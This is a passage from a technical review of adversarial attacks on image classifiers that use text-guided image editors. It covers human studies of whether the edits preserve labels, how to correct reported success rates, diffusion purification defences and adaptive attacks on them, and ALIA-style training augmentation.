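The text can still describe the change when the search runs in the latent. *CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) does this to help people keep their photographs out of face-recognition databases. It first finds the latent code of a face in StyleGAN and fine-tunes the generator until it reproduces that face accurately. The user then describes some makeup in words, and the program searches for a nearby code that CLIP scores as closer to the description and that known face-recognition models no longer match to the person. On models that the search hadn't used, it protected faces about 12 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. The makeup gives the changes an innocent explanation, but the double condition still applies, with the person's identity as the label. A term in the search therefore keeps the new code close to the original,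 because if it drifts too far, even friends won't recognise the person and a no-match result is correct.

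## How often do the edits change what the picture shows?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the picture's content changes in attacks that search a text-guided editor, so the best evidence comes from related cases. People rejected the original label for about 5% of LANCE's benign edits. In a study of attacks without text, people no longer saw the right class in 6% of attacked photographs and 30% of attacked pictures generated from scratch. Current editors also make many unrequested changes in benchmarks, but the benchmarks don't measure how often the class changes.

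### A definition based on people's labels

*SCOOTER* turns the double condition into something that a study can measure. As before, $o(x)$ is the label that people give to picture $x$, here the most common one, and $r$ is their average rating of how real the pictures look. The attack starts from a photograph $x$ that has exactly one correct label and that the classifier $f$ gets right. The attacked picture $x'$ must then satisfy

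$$o(x')=o(x),\qquad f(x')\neq o(x'),\qquad |r(x')-r(x)|\le\Delta.$$

In words, people's most common label stays the same, the classifier disagrees with it, and people rate the attacked pictures about as realistic as ordinary photographs. $\Delta$ is the largest allowed difference in average rating. The realism requirement goes beyond the double condition but still allows visible edits. A convincing snowy lawn would pass because the raters don't compare it with the original green one.

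Some ImageNet photographs don't fit the assumption of one correct label. SCOOTER kept only the validation photographs that show exactly one ImageNet object, which left 39,394 of 50,000. One excluded photograph shows both a cradle and a teddy bear, so either label would be correct.

### What SCOOTER measured

In the SCOOTER study, 346 participants each rated 50 ordinary photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They first had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. The study used six more pictures to check that they were paying attention.

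The researchers set $\Delta$ at 0.2 rating points and used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than 0.2. An ordinary significance test would have been a poor fit because a small study can miss a real difference.

All six attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Three change colours and three use diffusion models. None of them searches editing instructions.

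| Attack | What it changes | Fooled the classifier (%) | Rating of attacked pictures | Rating of ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colours of some regions | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours, region by region | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | The latent | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | The picture, redrawn near the original | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 |
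| ACA | The latent | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Every attack failed the test by a wide margin, with gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points. AdvPP's pictures looked the most real but fooled the classifier least often. Natural Color Fool fooled it most often, but its pictures were the easiest to spot.

These ratings don't measure how often the label changed, because participants judged whether a picture was modified and did not say what it showed. For example, a dog with a purple cast is obviously modified but is still a dog. The lack of class labels matters most for ACA, whose outputs SCOOTER describes as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object drawn abstractly. The attacked pictures are public, so other researchers could collect these labels without rerunning the attacks.

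### When people name the object

Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, did ask people what the pictures showed. Their attack, ScoreAG, uses a diffusion model that generates pictures of a given class, with no text. At each denoising step it follows the sum of three gradients:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_{y}(x_t)+s_x\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_{y}(x^*\mid x_t)+s_y\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_{y}\big(f(x_0)=\tilde{y}\mid x_t\big).$$

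The first term pulls the noisy picture $x_t$ towards natural pictures of the true class $y$. The second pulls it towards the original photograph $x^*$, and the third towards a finished picture $x_0$ that the classifier assigns to the wrong class $\tilde{y}$. The weights $s_x$ and $s_y$ set the balance. Without the second term, the same method generates attacked pictures from scratch.

Sixty people labelled 200 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten everyday classes such as ship, horse and truck. They could answer "Other / I don't know", and they saw the attacked pictures before the clean ones. The table compares the accuracy of the classifier and the people's majority vote.

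| Pictures (50 of each) | Classifier correct (%) | People correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98 | 100 |
| Generated normally | 94 | 94 |
| Real photographs, attacked | 2 | 94 |
| Generated and attacked | 0 | 70 |

People still recognised 47 of the 50 attacked photographs, so nearly all of the classifier's failures on them were real errors. With only 50 pictures, the true share that people would recognise could plausibly be from 84% to 98%.

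The 94% figure is probably optimistic for attacks through a text-guided editor. ScoreAG's generator is given the true class and keeps drawing it, whereas InstructPix2Pix has no such constraint and will turn a horse into a dragon if instructed to. CIFAR-10's ten classes are also easy to tell apart. Kollovieh and colleagues chose it partly because larger datasets contain many classes that only experts can distinguish. Most raters would not notice, for example, a malamute drawn in place of a husky.

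### What editors change without being asked

Image editors often make unrequested changes even in ordinary use, and attacks that rely on them inherit at least this problem. In *EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025), three people examined each of 783 edits from MagicBrush, a dataset of photographs, instructions and edited results. By majority vote, 85% of the edits followed the instruction, but only 8% did so without any surprise, while the other 77% were "accurate, but unexpected". In one example, the editor turned teardrop-shaped holes into stars as instructed but also added a line and changed the look of the wall. Raters found significant artefacts in 38% of the edits and counted an average of about six differences per edit.

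These edits come from older editors. *TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading editors from the first half of 2026, including Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image). Five people scored each edit from 1 to 5 on three criteria: following the instruction, leaving everything else unchanged and looking good. An edit passed a criterion if its average score was at least 4.5. The table gives the percentage of edits that passed, for 1,315 pairs of photographs and instructions.

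| Editor | Followed the instruction | Left the rest alone | Looked good | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 46.0 | 42.1 | 38.0 | 22.3 |
| Grok Imagine Pro | 46.9 | 39.2 | 36.6 | 20.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 45.6 | 35.3 | 34.4 | 19.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 41.4 | 38.4 | 28.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 42.0 | 9.6 | 21.0 | 5.7 |

Even the best editor left the rest of the picture unchanged in fewer than half of the cases. But Agrawal and colleagues chose difficult edits, such as new viewpoints for buildings and new poses for animals, and an edit had to be nearly perfect to pass. An edit that slightly moves a window behind a dog fails, even though the label is still correct. Simple edits did much better. On the hand-written instructions, Nano Banana 2 met all three criteria in nearly 80% of colour changes. Only around 20% of background edits, which include changes of weather,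 passed, although attack studies treat them as routine.

An editor does the most damage to an attack study when it discards the photograph and draws a new picture. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) found that OmniGen2 and Step1X-Edit each did this in 17% of editing tasks, FLUX.1 Kontext in 14.4%, InstructPix2Pix in 3.4% and IC-Edit in 0.6%. The researchers suspect that FLUX.1 Kontext is more likely to discard the source because its training mixes small edits with pictures composed from references. The tasks include screenshots and diagrams as well as photographs, so the rates for photographs alone may differ.

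Instruct2Attack is built on InstructPix2Pix, so it benefits from that editor's low rate. But InstructPix2Pix scored only 0.26 out of 1 for following instructions, the lowest of the eight editors tested, compared with 0.52 for FLUX.1 Kontext and 0.77 for GPT-Image-1. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues also found editors returning the picture unchanged. In a robustness test, a new picture without the object can make a classifier seem less robust than it is, because its answer looks like an error, while an unchanged photograph can make it seem more robust, because it appears to have coped with an edit.

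### Instructions that contradict the label

An edit can change an image's correct label even when the editor does exactly what the user asked. ImageNet has a green mamba class, but if an editor follows the instruction "make the snake brown", most people would no longer call the snake a green mamba. Similarly, on Places365, "make it in snow" can turn a wheat field into a snowfield.

SCOOTER includes a borderline case, a photograph labelled "green lizard" to which Natural Color Fool added strong, unrealistic red colouring. Someone who knows the species may still recognise the shape, but someone who goes by the name will hesitate. No rule about pixels can settle whether the label still applies, because that depends on what makes something a green lizard.

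This is the easiest cause to prevent when the instruction is in plain words. A person can compare "make it brown" with the label "green mamba" before running the editor, and the rules in Instruct2Attack's GPT-4 prompt are meant to automate this check. When the search changes an embedding or a latent instead, there may be no readable instruction to compare.

### Changes that bring other changes with them

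Editors learn from pictures in which some things usually appear together, so removing or adding one of them can affect the other. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In CANDID-PTX, one of the paper's datasets, only 1% of the X-rays show a drain without a pneumothorax, so a classifier can score well by detecting the drain.

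Testing whether a classifier detects pneumothorax by looking for the chest drain requires X-rays that show the drain but no pneumothorax. LANCE's editing method removed the drain along with the pneumothorax, because the image model used for the edits had also learned to associate the two. Such a classifier would then have correctly answered "no pneumothorax", and the test would have missed its flaw.

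RadEdit prevents this with two masks. The edit mask $E$ marks what should change, here the pneumothorax, and the keep mask $K$ marks what must stay, here the drain. At each denoising step, the program computes

$$\begin{aligned}e_t&=E\odot e_t^{\text{text}}+(1-E)\odot e_t^{\text{blank}},\\x_{t-1}&=x'_{t-1}+K\odot\big(x^{o}_{t-1}-x'_{t-1}\big).\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, $e_t^{\text{text}}$ is the noise prediction guided by the text and $e_t^{\text{blank}}$ is the prediction without text, so the text affects only the area inside the edit mask. Denoising with $e_t$ gives $x'_{t-1}$. The second line then restores the original $x^{o}_{t-1}$, at that step's noise level, inside the keep mask. The area outside both masks can still change, which avoids a visible seam around the edit.

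The test then compared a classifier trained on CANDID-PTX with one trained on a different dataset and also trained to outline the pneumothorax and the drain. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Classifier | Ordinary test X-rays | Edited X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Also trained to outline | 93.7 | 81.7 |

These edits are supposed to change the label, so the classifier is wrong if its answer doesn't change too. An edit that left some of the pneumothorax in place would make a correct classifier look wrong. But the second classifier's error rate was only 18%. Even if failed edits caused all of those errors, they would account for less than a quarter of the first classifier's 82%.

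Pérez-García and colleagues also measured how well the methods preserve anatomy. They edited images of healthy lungs to add fluid, and had a program outline the lungs before and after. They then scored how closely each outline overlapped with the original one, with 100 being a perfect match. The score was 95.5 before editing, 93.9 after RadEdit and about 80 after LANCE's method, which had shifted the lung borders.

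For a husky, a keep mask over the dog would rule out most accidental changes of breed, and an attack that still succeeded would have done so because of the surroundings. But someone has to draw the masks or trust a program to do it. RadEdit tested DiffEdit, which predicts its own edit mask, and found that the mask often missed part of the pneumothorax and included the drain. The paper also warns that masks reduce unwanted changes but can't guarantee that none occur.

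### A search collects the editor's mistakes

An attack also makes such changes more common, because it keeps the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, including those where the object is missing. For example, removing the CLIP term from Zhu and colleagues' word search lowered people's rating of how much of the animal they could see from 8.1 to 3.3 out of 10.

People recognised 94% of the pictures that ScoreAG's model generated normally, but only 70% of those it generated under attack. The attack steers the model towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and Kollovieh and colleagues then kept only those that had fooled the classifier, so both steps favour badly drawn pictures.

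Keeping only the edits that the classifier gets wrong can greatly raise the share that have lost the object. Suppose an attacker draws fresh noise until the classifier fails, and each draw has a 3.4% chance of producing a new picture without the object, which is InstructPix2Pix's rate in ImagenWorld. Suppose also that the classifier makes real errors on 5% of the other edits, a figure invented for this example. Each draw then has a 3.4% chance of a false success and a 4.8% chance of a real one ($0.966\times5\%$). About 41% of the recorded successes would therefore lack the object, compared with 3.4% of all edits.

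Checking a random sample of all edits can be badly misleading about the edits that fool the classifier. Even if an editor preserves the label 95% of the time, most of the other 5% will look like classifier errors.

### Asking another model

A CLIP filter takes little compute and removes pictures in which the object has clearly gone. But CLIP was trained on photographs, much as classifiers are, so it may make the same mistakes. The filter throws away a real classifier error if neither model recognises a dog in fog, and it may keep a picture of an empty dog run if both models rely on the background.

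In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu and colleagues reject CLIP as a judge for this reason. In one experiment, they made pictures of police cars, ambulances, taxis and school buses to fool one version of CLIP. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on that version and 28% to 63% of the time on five others. Checking the pictures with a second version of CLIP would therefore have rejected many of them. Without human labels, we can't tell whether the second model made the same mistake as the first or the edit had actually changed the vehicle.

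Vision-language models can answer more specific questions, but they aren't reliable judges yet either. In EditInspector, the best score among several models for judging whether an edit was accurate was 70.3%. GPT-4o described the main difference correctly in 39% of cases, and Yosef and colleagues found that 60% of the differences it listed matched none that people had noted. Later models do better in some respects. In ImagenWorld, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people's overall rankings about as well as people agreed with each other, though it was too lenient about visual flaws.

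The automatic rater in TECCI, built on Gemini 3 Flash, matched people's overall verdicts with 74.7% accuracy. On average, about 17% of the edits passed all three criteria, so if accuracy here means simple agreement on pass or fail, a program that failed every edit would have scored about 83%.

Researchers use such judges anyway because they are cheaper. SCOOTER estimates that a full human study of one attack costs about £215, while having GPT-4o rate up to 2,966 attacked pictures costs about $4.90. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the pictures from four of the attacks, but to 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It missed most of the pictures that people also found hardest to spot.

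### Limiting the distance

An LPIPS limit would reject most cases where an editor draws a completely new picture, but it is much less effective at catching small changes in important places.

LPIPS averages differences over the whole image. Suppose a dog's head fills 5% of the picture and the editor replaces it with a wolf's head, producing a local distance of 1.0 there and none elsewhere. The average is then

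$$0.05\times1.0+0.95\times0=0.05,$$

a sixth of Instruct2Attack's limit of 0.3.

ScoreAG gives an example of a large but harmless change. In a photograph of a tiger shark, the attack removed a small fish nearby, and the classifier switched to "hammerhead". Some colour values changed by as much as 188 out of 255, nearly 50 times the common bound of 4, but the picture still showed a tiger shark.

SCOOTER also compared people's realism ratings with 15 automatic measures of the difference between an attacked picture and its original. Even for the best measure, TOPIQ, the correlation with the ratings was rarely above 0.3, and for three of the attacks it was near zero. This is only indirect evidence about whether edits change the correct label, but it gives little reason to expect that a better distance measure alone would solve the problem.

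### An unattacked twin

LPIPS is more useful when it compares the attacked picture with an unattacked version made from the same prompt and noise, as Hu and colleagues do. They require the classifier to label the unattacked version correctly. If that version clearly shows a canoe and the attacked picture is almost identical, the attacked picture also shows a canoe. Judging whether two pictures nearly match requires less understanding than judging whether one of them shows a canoe, so an attack has less to exploit.

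Text-guided editors can produce the twin without extra computation. Instruct2Attack's first round, in which both arrays contain only ones, already makes the benign edit from the same photograph, instruction and noise. But the attack measures LPIPS from the original photograph, so its limit of 0.3 covers both the snow and any change the search makes to the dog. Measuring from the benign edit instead would exclude the snow and allow a much tighter limit on the search. People would then only have to check that the benign edits preserve the label.

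The method is inconclusive when the two pictures differ moderately, as SD-NAE's do. Their average distance is too large to show that the object is still there, but it doesn't prove that the object is gone, so people still need to look at the pictures.

### Broader labels

Hu and colleagues also changed what counts as an error. Under ImageNet's labels, an attack succeeds if the classifier takes a great white shark for a tiger shark. A small edit can cause that answer, but it can also make the answer correct by changing which shark the picture shows. They therefore used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, to group the classes into broader categories. They removed categories that were too general and picked a middle level, such as "boat" for canoes. Under this definition, an attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer falls outside the original category, so mistaking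 one shark for another no longer counts.

The table gives average success rates in per cent over six networks, for two choices of surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50 surrogate, broad labels | ConvNeXt surrogate, ImageNet labels | ConvNeXt surrogate, broad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSUR | 62.0 | 47.9 | 75.8 | 57.4 |
| SD-NAE | 47.4 | 31.8 | 67.3 | 36.1 |
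| MI-FGSM | 41.5 | 22.8 | 44.9 | 46.4 |
| VENOM | 34.4 | 34.9 | 44.6 | 45.0 |

With the ResNet-50 surrogate, the success rate of InSUR, the latent attack with a look-ahead, falls from 62.0% to 47.9%, and SD-NAE's falls from 47.4% to 31.8%. Hu and colleagues generated new pictures for the broad labels, with prompts such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", instead of rescoring the old ones, so these drops don't measure the share of successes that were confusions between neighbouring classes. VENOM's success rate rose slightly with both surrogates, which couldn't happen if a stricter rule were applied to the same pictures.

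The new prompt may have helped SD-NAE keep its objects. The attack changes the embedding of the class word, and a second word for the category could limit how much the picture changes. The average distance between the attacked images and their unattacked counterparts also fell, from 0.457 to 0.308. The drop in success could therefore reflect fewer redrawn objects as well as stricter scoring.

With broad labels, an edit that turns a husky into a malamute no longer counts as a success, because both are dogs. An edit that turns a hamster into a human still does, because "human" lies outside any category for hamsters. Broad labels also discard real errors that matter to some users, such as mistaking a toxic mushroom for an edible one. The twin and the broad labels therefore work best together.

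### Correcting a success rate for lost labels

Human labels make it possible to correct a reported rate. Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 photographs right, and an attack changes its answer on 900 of them, a reported success rate of 90%. Researchers draw 200 of those 900 pictures at random and ask people to name the object, with "none of these" as an option. The majority gives the original label for 140, or 70%. The estimated number of real errors is then

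$$900\times0.70=630,$$

and the corrected success rate is 63%. With a sample of 200, the 70% is uncertain by about 6 points either way, which puts the corrected rate between roughly 57% and 69%.

That figure measures how often the attacker gets a valid adversarial picture. To find the classifier's error rate on valid pictures, we also have to remove the invalid ones from the total. If all 100 pictures that failed to fool the classifier kept their labels, 730 valid pictures remain, and the classifier gets 630 of them wrong, or 86%. Both numbers are correct, and a study should state which one it reports.

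ScoreAG's results allow the same correction with real data. The classifier got 49 of the 50 attacked photographs wrong, but three of the 50 no longer matched their label. That leaves 46 or 47 real errors, depending on whether the one picture the classifier got right was among those three, so the success rate drops from 98% to 92% or 94%. For the pictures generated from scratch, it drops from 100% to 70%.

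Instruct2Attack has no such labels, but we can calculate how much they could change its success rate. In its best-known result, it overturned at least about 94% of the adversarially trained Swin-L's correct answers. If 6% of those pictures no longer matched their original label, as with ScoreAG's attacked photographs, the corrected rate would be 88%. If the share were 30%, as with the pictures ScoreAG generated from scratch, the corrected rate would be 66%. It would fall below 50% only if the editor had removed or replaced the object in nearly half of the apparent successes.

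## Which defences help, and can edited images make classifiers more robust?

Purification undoes about two thirds of the damage that Instruct2Attack does to ImageNet classifiers if the attacker ignores the defence, but an attacker who plans for it still succeeds most of the time. Classifiers adversarially trained against pixel noise did worse than undefended ones. Training on text-edited photographs has raised accuracy on some real photographs, but nobody seems to have tested whether it protects classifiers from attacks that use an editor.

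### How DiffPure cleans a picture

Purification cleans each picture before classification and does not change the classifier. Liu and colleagues tested DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure first mixes the incoming picture $x_a$ with a moderate amount of random noise, as in diffusion model training. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier gets the result. The main thing the defender must choose is the noise level $t^*$.

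Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures steadily closer together. Adversarial noise is faint and local, so a modest amount of random noise drowns it. Too much would also drown the dog. They show that, with high probability, the purified picture $\hat{x}$ differs from the clean original $x$ by at most

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|\le\|x_a-x\|+A(t^*),$$

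where $A$ grows with the noise level. If the attacker made only a faint change, the first term is small, and a low noise level keeps the second one small too. If the attacker covered the lawn in snow, the first term is already large, and the bound guarantees very little.

The way the method works makes the snow likely to survive, though the bound alone doesn't prove it. Noise strong enough to hide a white lawn would also hide most of the dog. Snowy lawns also occur in ordinary photographs, so denoising won't tend to remove them.

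DiffPure also lowers the six ImageNet networks' accuracy on unedited photographs by 4 to 6 points. Plain snow edits lower the accuracy of the most sensitive of these networks by about the same amount, so DiffPure would hardly be worth using against benign edits alone.

### An attacker who ignores the defence

In the first test, Liu and colleagues attacked the undefended classifiers and then purified the pictures. The table gives accuracies in per cent and includes the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, the noise attack with the same LPIPS limit.

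| Classifier | Unedited, purified | Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, purified | Instruct2Attack, purified | Instruct2Attack, not purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.70 | 61.98 | 42.47 | 1.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.54 | 68.56 | 46.87 | 2.11 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.10 | 75.94 | 53.34 | 8.93 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.68 | 76.40 | 52.71 | 9.32 |
| Swin-B | 76.60 | 75.00 | 50.65 | 8.81 |
| Swin-L | 81.40 | 79.86 | 55.18 | 8.40 |

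Purification makes the noise attack almost harmless, although that attack otherwise reduces the accuracy of all these networks to practically zero. Instruct2Attack remains much more effective after purification. It leaves Swin-L with 55.18% accuracy, compared with 73.56% for the next strongest attack, which adds optimised fog to the photograph.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their edits are natural changes, which denoising is less likely to remove. The last two columns only partly support this. Purification raises Swin-L's accuracy on the same attacked pictures from 8.40% to 55.18%. So for at least 47 of every 100 photographs, the error depended on something that a little noise could remove, and the snow alone probably didn't cause it. Collins and colleagues point out that many defences fail on unaltered photographs that fool classifiers, because there is no added pattern to remove, but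 purification reverses most of Instruct2Attack's successes.

The same recovery suggests that most of the recovered pictures still showed the original object and so kept a correct label, although a classifier can sometimes guess the right class from the surroundings. DiffPure doesn't know the original label, so if the editor had turned the husky into a wolf, the purified picture would presumably still show a wolf. For the pictures that stayed wrong, purification can't show whether the classifier made a real error because of visible changes or the picture no longer showed the original object.

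Purification also changes the ranking of the instructions. On undefended networks, the instructions that GPT-4 wrote for each photograph were the least effective, and the sketch instruction was among the most effective. After purification, average accuracy was 48.5% with GPT-4's instructions, level with the vintage photo instruction, and 52.0% with the sketch instruction. Perhaps the sketch attack relies more on fine lines, which noise blurs, while an added object survives. An added object can also make the classifier's new answer reasonable, as with the teddy bear in the crib.

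On Places365, scene classifiers defended by purification keep 27% to 31% accuracy under Instruct2Attack, 36% to 40% under StAdv and 45% to 49% under pixel noise, compared with about 52% on unedited photographs. Instruct2Attack probably lowers accuracy more partly because some of its edits change the correct label, and a purifier won't turn a snowfield back into a wheat field.

### An attacker who plans for it

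An adaptive attack includes the purifier in the search. Liu and colleagues did this with two standard techniques. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) purifies the picture normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had changed nothing, which avoids tracing gradients through the purifier. EOT (expectation over transformation) averages the gradient over several random purifications, because each one gives a slightly different picture.

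| Purified classifier | No attack | PGD noise | Lagrangian Perceptual Attack | StAdv | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 9.0 |
| Swin-B | 80.0 | 68.5 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 20.5 |

When Instruct2Attack did not account for the purifier, these three networks kept 43.5% to 52.5% accuracy on the same photographs. Adapting the attack to the purifier lowered their accuracy by another 31 to 44 percentage points. This is also Instruct2Attack's clearest advantage over noise in the paper.

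However, the test is small. It uses 200 photographs, only the snow instruction, and at most 50 search steps, compared with up to 200 steps in the main experiments. With so few photographs, each accuracy is uncertain by several percentage points, but that is far too little to explain the gap between 20.5% and 62.5%.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the gradient shortcut, BPDA, works against simple purifiers such as blurring or JPEG compression because they barely change a clean picture. Diffusion purifiers change even clean pictures considerably, so the shortcut's gradients no longer match what the purifier does, and the attack becomes much weaker. *FlowPure* (2025) also treats BPDA as the weaker of its two adaptive attacks, and reports that none of the purifiers it tested was practical against an attacker with full access.

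All the accuracies in the table are therefore probably too high, and I2A's lead over the noise attacks may be exaggerated. The shortcut's assumption that the purifier changes nothing is roughly true for a coarse change such as snow, but badly wrong for fine noise, which the purifier mostly removes. The shortcut may therefore weaken the noise attacks more than it weakens I2A, though nobody seems to have checked this.

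Purification has performed poorly in better tests. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one group used the full gradients and measured the accuracy of purified classifiers under attack at about 46.84%. Another group also controlled the purifier's randomness and got 16.8%. *TARO* (2026) describes tests with DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes guided by measures such as LPIPS. DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of a DiffPure variant to 0.0% on the small images of CIFAR-10.

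DiffBreak needs no editing instruction to change an image. This suggests that an attack gets past a purifier because its changes are coarse and close to natural image statistics, and that an instruction is one convenient way to make them.

Tests in this area are often small because they take so much computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack on a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The attack ran for two days on two data-centre GPUs, each processing 16 pictures a day, so it covered about 64 pictures. The estimated worst-case accuracy after 100 rounds was 14.1%. Because the purifier is random, it sometimes fails on pictures it usually handles, so an attacker who tries 100 times will sometimes succeed by luck. Purifying the final pictures again with fresh noise would show how many still fool the classifier.

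### ALIA, or editing the training photographs

Defenders can also use image editors to add training data. *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) presents ALIA, a diffusion-based method that edits training photographs so that the same animals appear in more kinds of places. Prabhu and colleagues contrast this earlier work with LANCE, which they built to find a classifier's weaknesses.

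ALIA begins by captioning every training photograph. GPT-4 condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten descriptions of settings that don't depend on the class. One description for wildlife-camera photographs was "near a large body of water in the middle of a field". The program adds the class name to each description and edits the photographs to match, usually with Img2Img, which adds some noise to the photograph's latent representation, then removes noise guided by the new caption.

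Two filters then remove failed edits. The first uses CLIP and keeps an image only if it matches "a photo of a bird" better than vaguer captions such as "a photo of an object". This removes edits that went completely wrong, but not those that changed the bird's species.

The second filter uses a classifier trained on the original photographs. For each class $k$, ALIA computes the classifier's average confidence $t_k$ in the right answer on the training photographs. It discards an edited picture $x'$ with predicted class $\hat{y}$ if

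$$p_{\hat{y}}(x')\ge t_{\hat{y}} .$$

When a classifier makes a confident prediction on an edited image, the edit probably changed too little to be useful if the prediction is right, and probably changed the image's class if it is wrong.

Suppose the threshold for "timber wolf" is 80%, and the classifier labels an edited husky photograph "timber wolf" with 90% confidence. ALIA discards the picture. That is correct if the editor drew a wolf. But if the husky is intact and the snow misled the classifier, ALIA has discarded a picture that could have corrected the mistake. At 60% confidence, it would keep the picture with the label "husky", even if it shows a wolf. The filter relies on the classifier's confidence, which semantic attacks exploit.

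### How much ALIA helps

Dunlap and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on three datasets. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test used two locations absent from training. CUB has 200 bird species. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In its training set, every land bird is on land and every water bird is on water, but the test set mixes birds and backgrounds. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

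| Dataset | Edits from a handwritten caption | Edits from ALIA's captions | ALIA's captions and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.92 | 82.57 | 84.87 |
| CUB | 71.02 | 71.25 | 72.70 |
| Waterbirds | 63.64 | 70.22 | 71.40 |

On iWildCam, ALIA scored 17 points higher than the original photographs alone, which gave 67.51%. The best alternative reached 77.56%, and ALIA also beat adding real photographs from new locations. On Waterbirds, ALIA beat the other augmentation methods by about 7 points, but adding real photographs helped more. On CUB, where the test photographs are much like the training ones, ALIA gained about 3 points, slightly less than RandAugment, a standard set of random changes to colour and geometry.

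The filters added between 1 and 2.5 points. On iWildCam and Waterbirds, that is no more than the spread between training runs.

Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge as a caveat to the iWildCam result that they took the descriptions from empty photographs of the test locations. None of those photographs went into training, but the descriptions guided ALIA towards the kinds of places in the test set. The gain shows that edits can prepare a classifier for a change someone can already describe, but it is weaker evidence that they help with unexpected changes.

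These numbers come from experiments that Dunlap and colleagues reran after a user found a bug in the code that saves trained models. Ordinary augmentation now beats ALIA on CUB, and the researchers also replaced a dataset of aeroplanes with Waterbirds. They claim gains of up to 7% over other augmentation methods in the corrected paper, but their project page still lists gains of up to 15%.

The choice of editor made a large difference. With InstructPix2Pix, the editor inside Instruct2Attack, iWildCam accuracy was 76.23% instead of 84.87%. It often gave the pictures an airbrushed look or erased most of what they showed. On Waterbirds, however, Img2Img produced very poor edits, so the researchers used InstructPix2Pix instead. Adding more edited pictures didn't always help. On CUB, accuracy rose until they amounted to 20% of the original training set, and then fell.

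### Real photographs and more of the same edits

ALIA's tests on iWildCam and CUB use real photographs. In the most relevant comparison from another study, Li and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of training photographs without redrawing the animals, and gained 1.5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Effective Data Augmentation with Diffusion Models* (Trabucco et al., 2023) reports gains from diffusion edits when a classifier has only a few examples per class, and on a real weed-recognition task.

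Real pictures may be better training data than edited ones. Burg et al. (2023) compared many ways of making training pictures with diffusion models in *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation*. None worked as well as a simple search for similar pictures in the diffusion model's own training data. For a classifier that fails on huskies in snow, looking for photographs of huskies in snow is a sensible first step.

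None of these studies tested its classifiers against editor-based attacks. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) comes closest to an attack, as it uses feedback from the classifier to refine the prompts for new training images. It reports better results than ALIA with less data, and attributes this partly to the feedback, which ALIA lacks. Searching for images that are difficult for a classifier can therefore help training, at least when a second signal keeps them close to the intended test photographs.

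Liu and colleagues propose using Instruct2Attack to generate training pictures that make classifiers more robust, but they report no test of this. A classifier trained on these pictures would very likely improve on new Instruct2Attack pictures, because adversarial training usually helps against the attack it uses. That improvement wouldn't show that the classifier had become better at recognising huskies in real snow.

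### When a changed object keeps its old label

Every edited training picture keeps the label of its original photograph, so an edit that changes the class creates a wrong label. Suppose someone adds 1,000 edited pictures to 5,000 photographs. If 5% of the edits no longer match their labels, the rate that people found for LANCE, then 50 of the 6,000 training labels (0.8%) are wrong. If the rate is 30%, as it was for the attacked pictures that ScoreAG generated from scratch, 300 labels (5%) are wrong.

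Such errors are also worse than random ones. Hu and colleagues warn that a search can fool the generator instead of the classifier, so a search for husky images that the classifier gets wrong will often produce wolves. Training on those images with the label "husky" then teaches the classifier to call wolves huskies.

Testing on more pictures from the same attack would reward this mistake. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacked pictures labelled "husky" really show wolves. A perfect classifier answers "timber wolf" for those 300 and scores 70%, while one that has learned to answer "husky" every time scores 100% but will do worse on photographs of real wolves.

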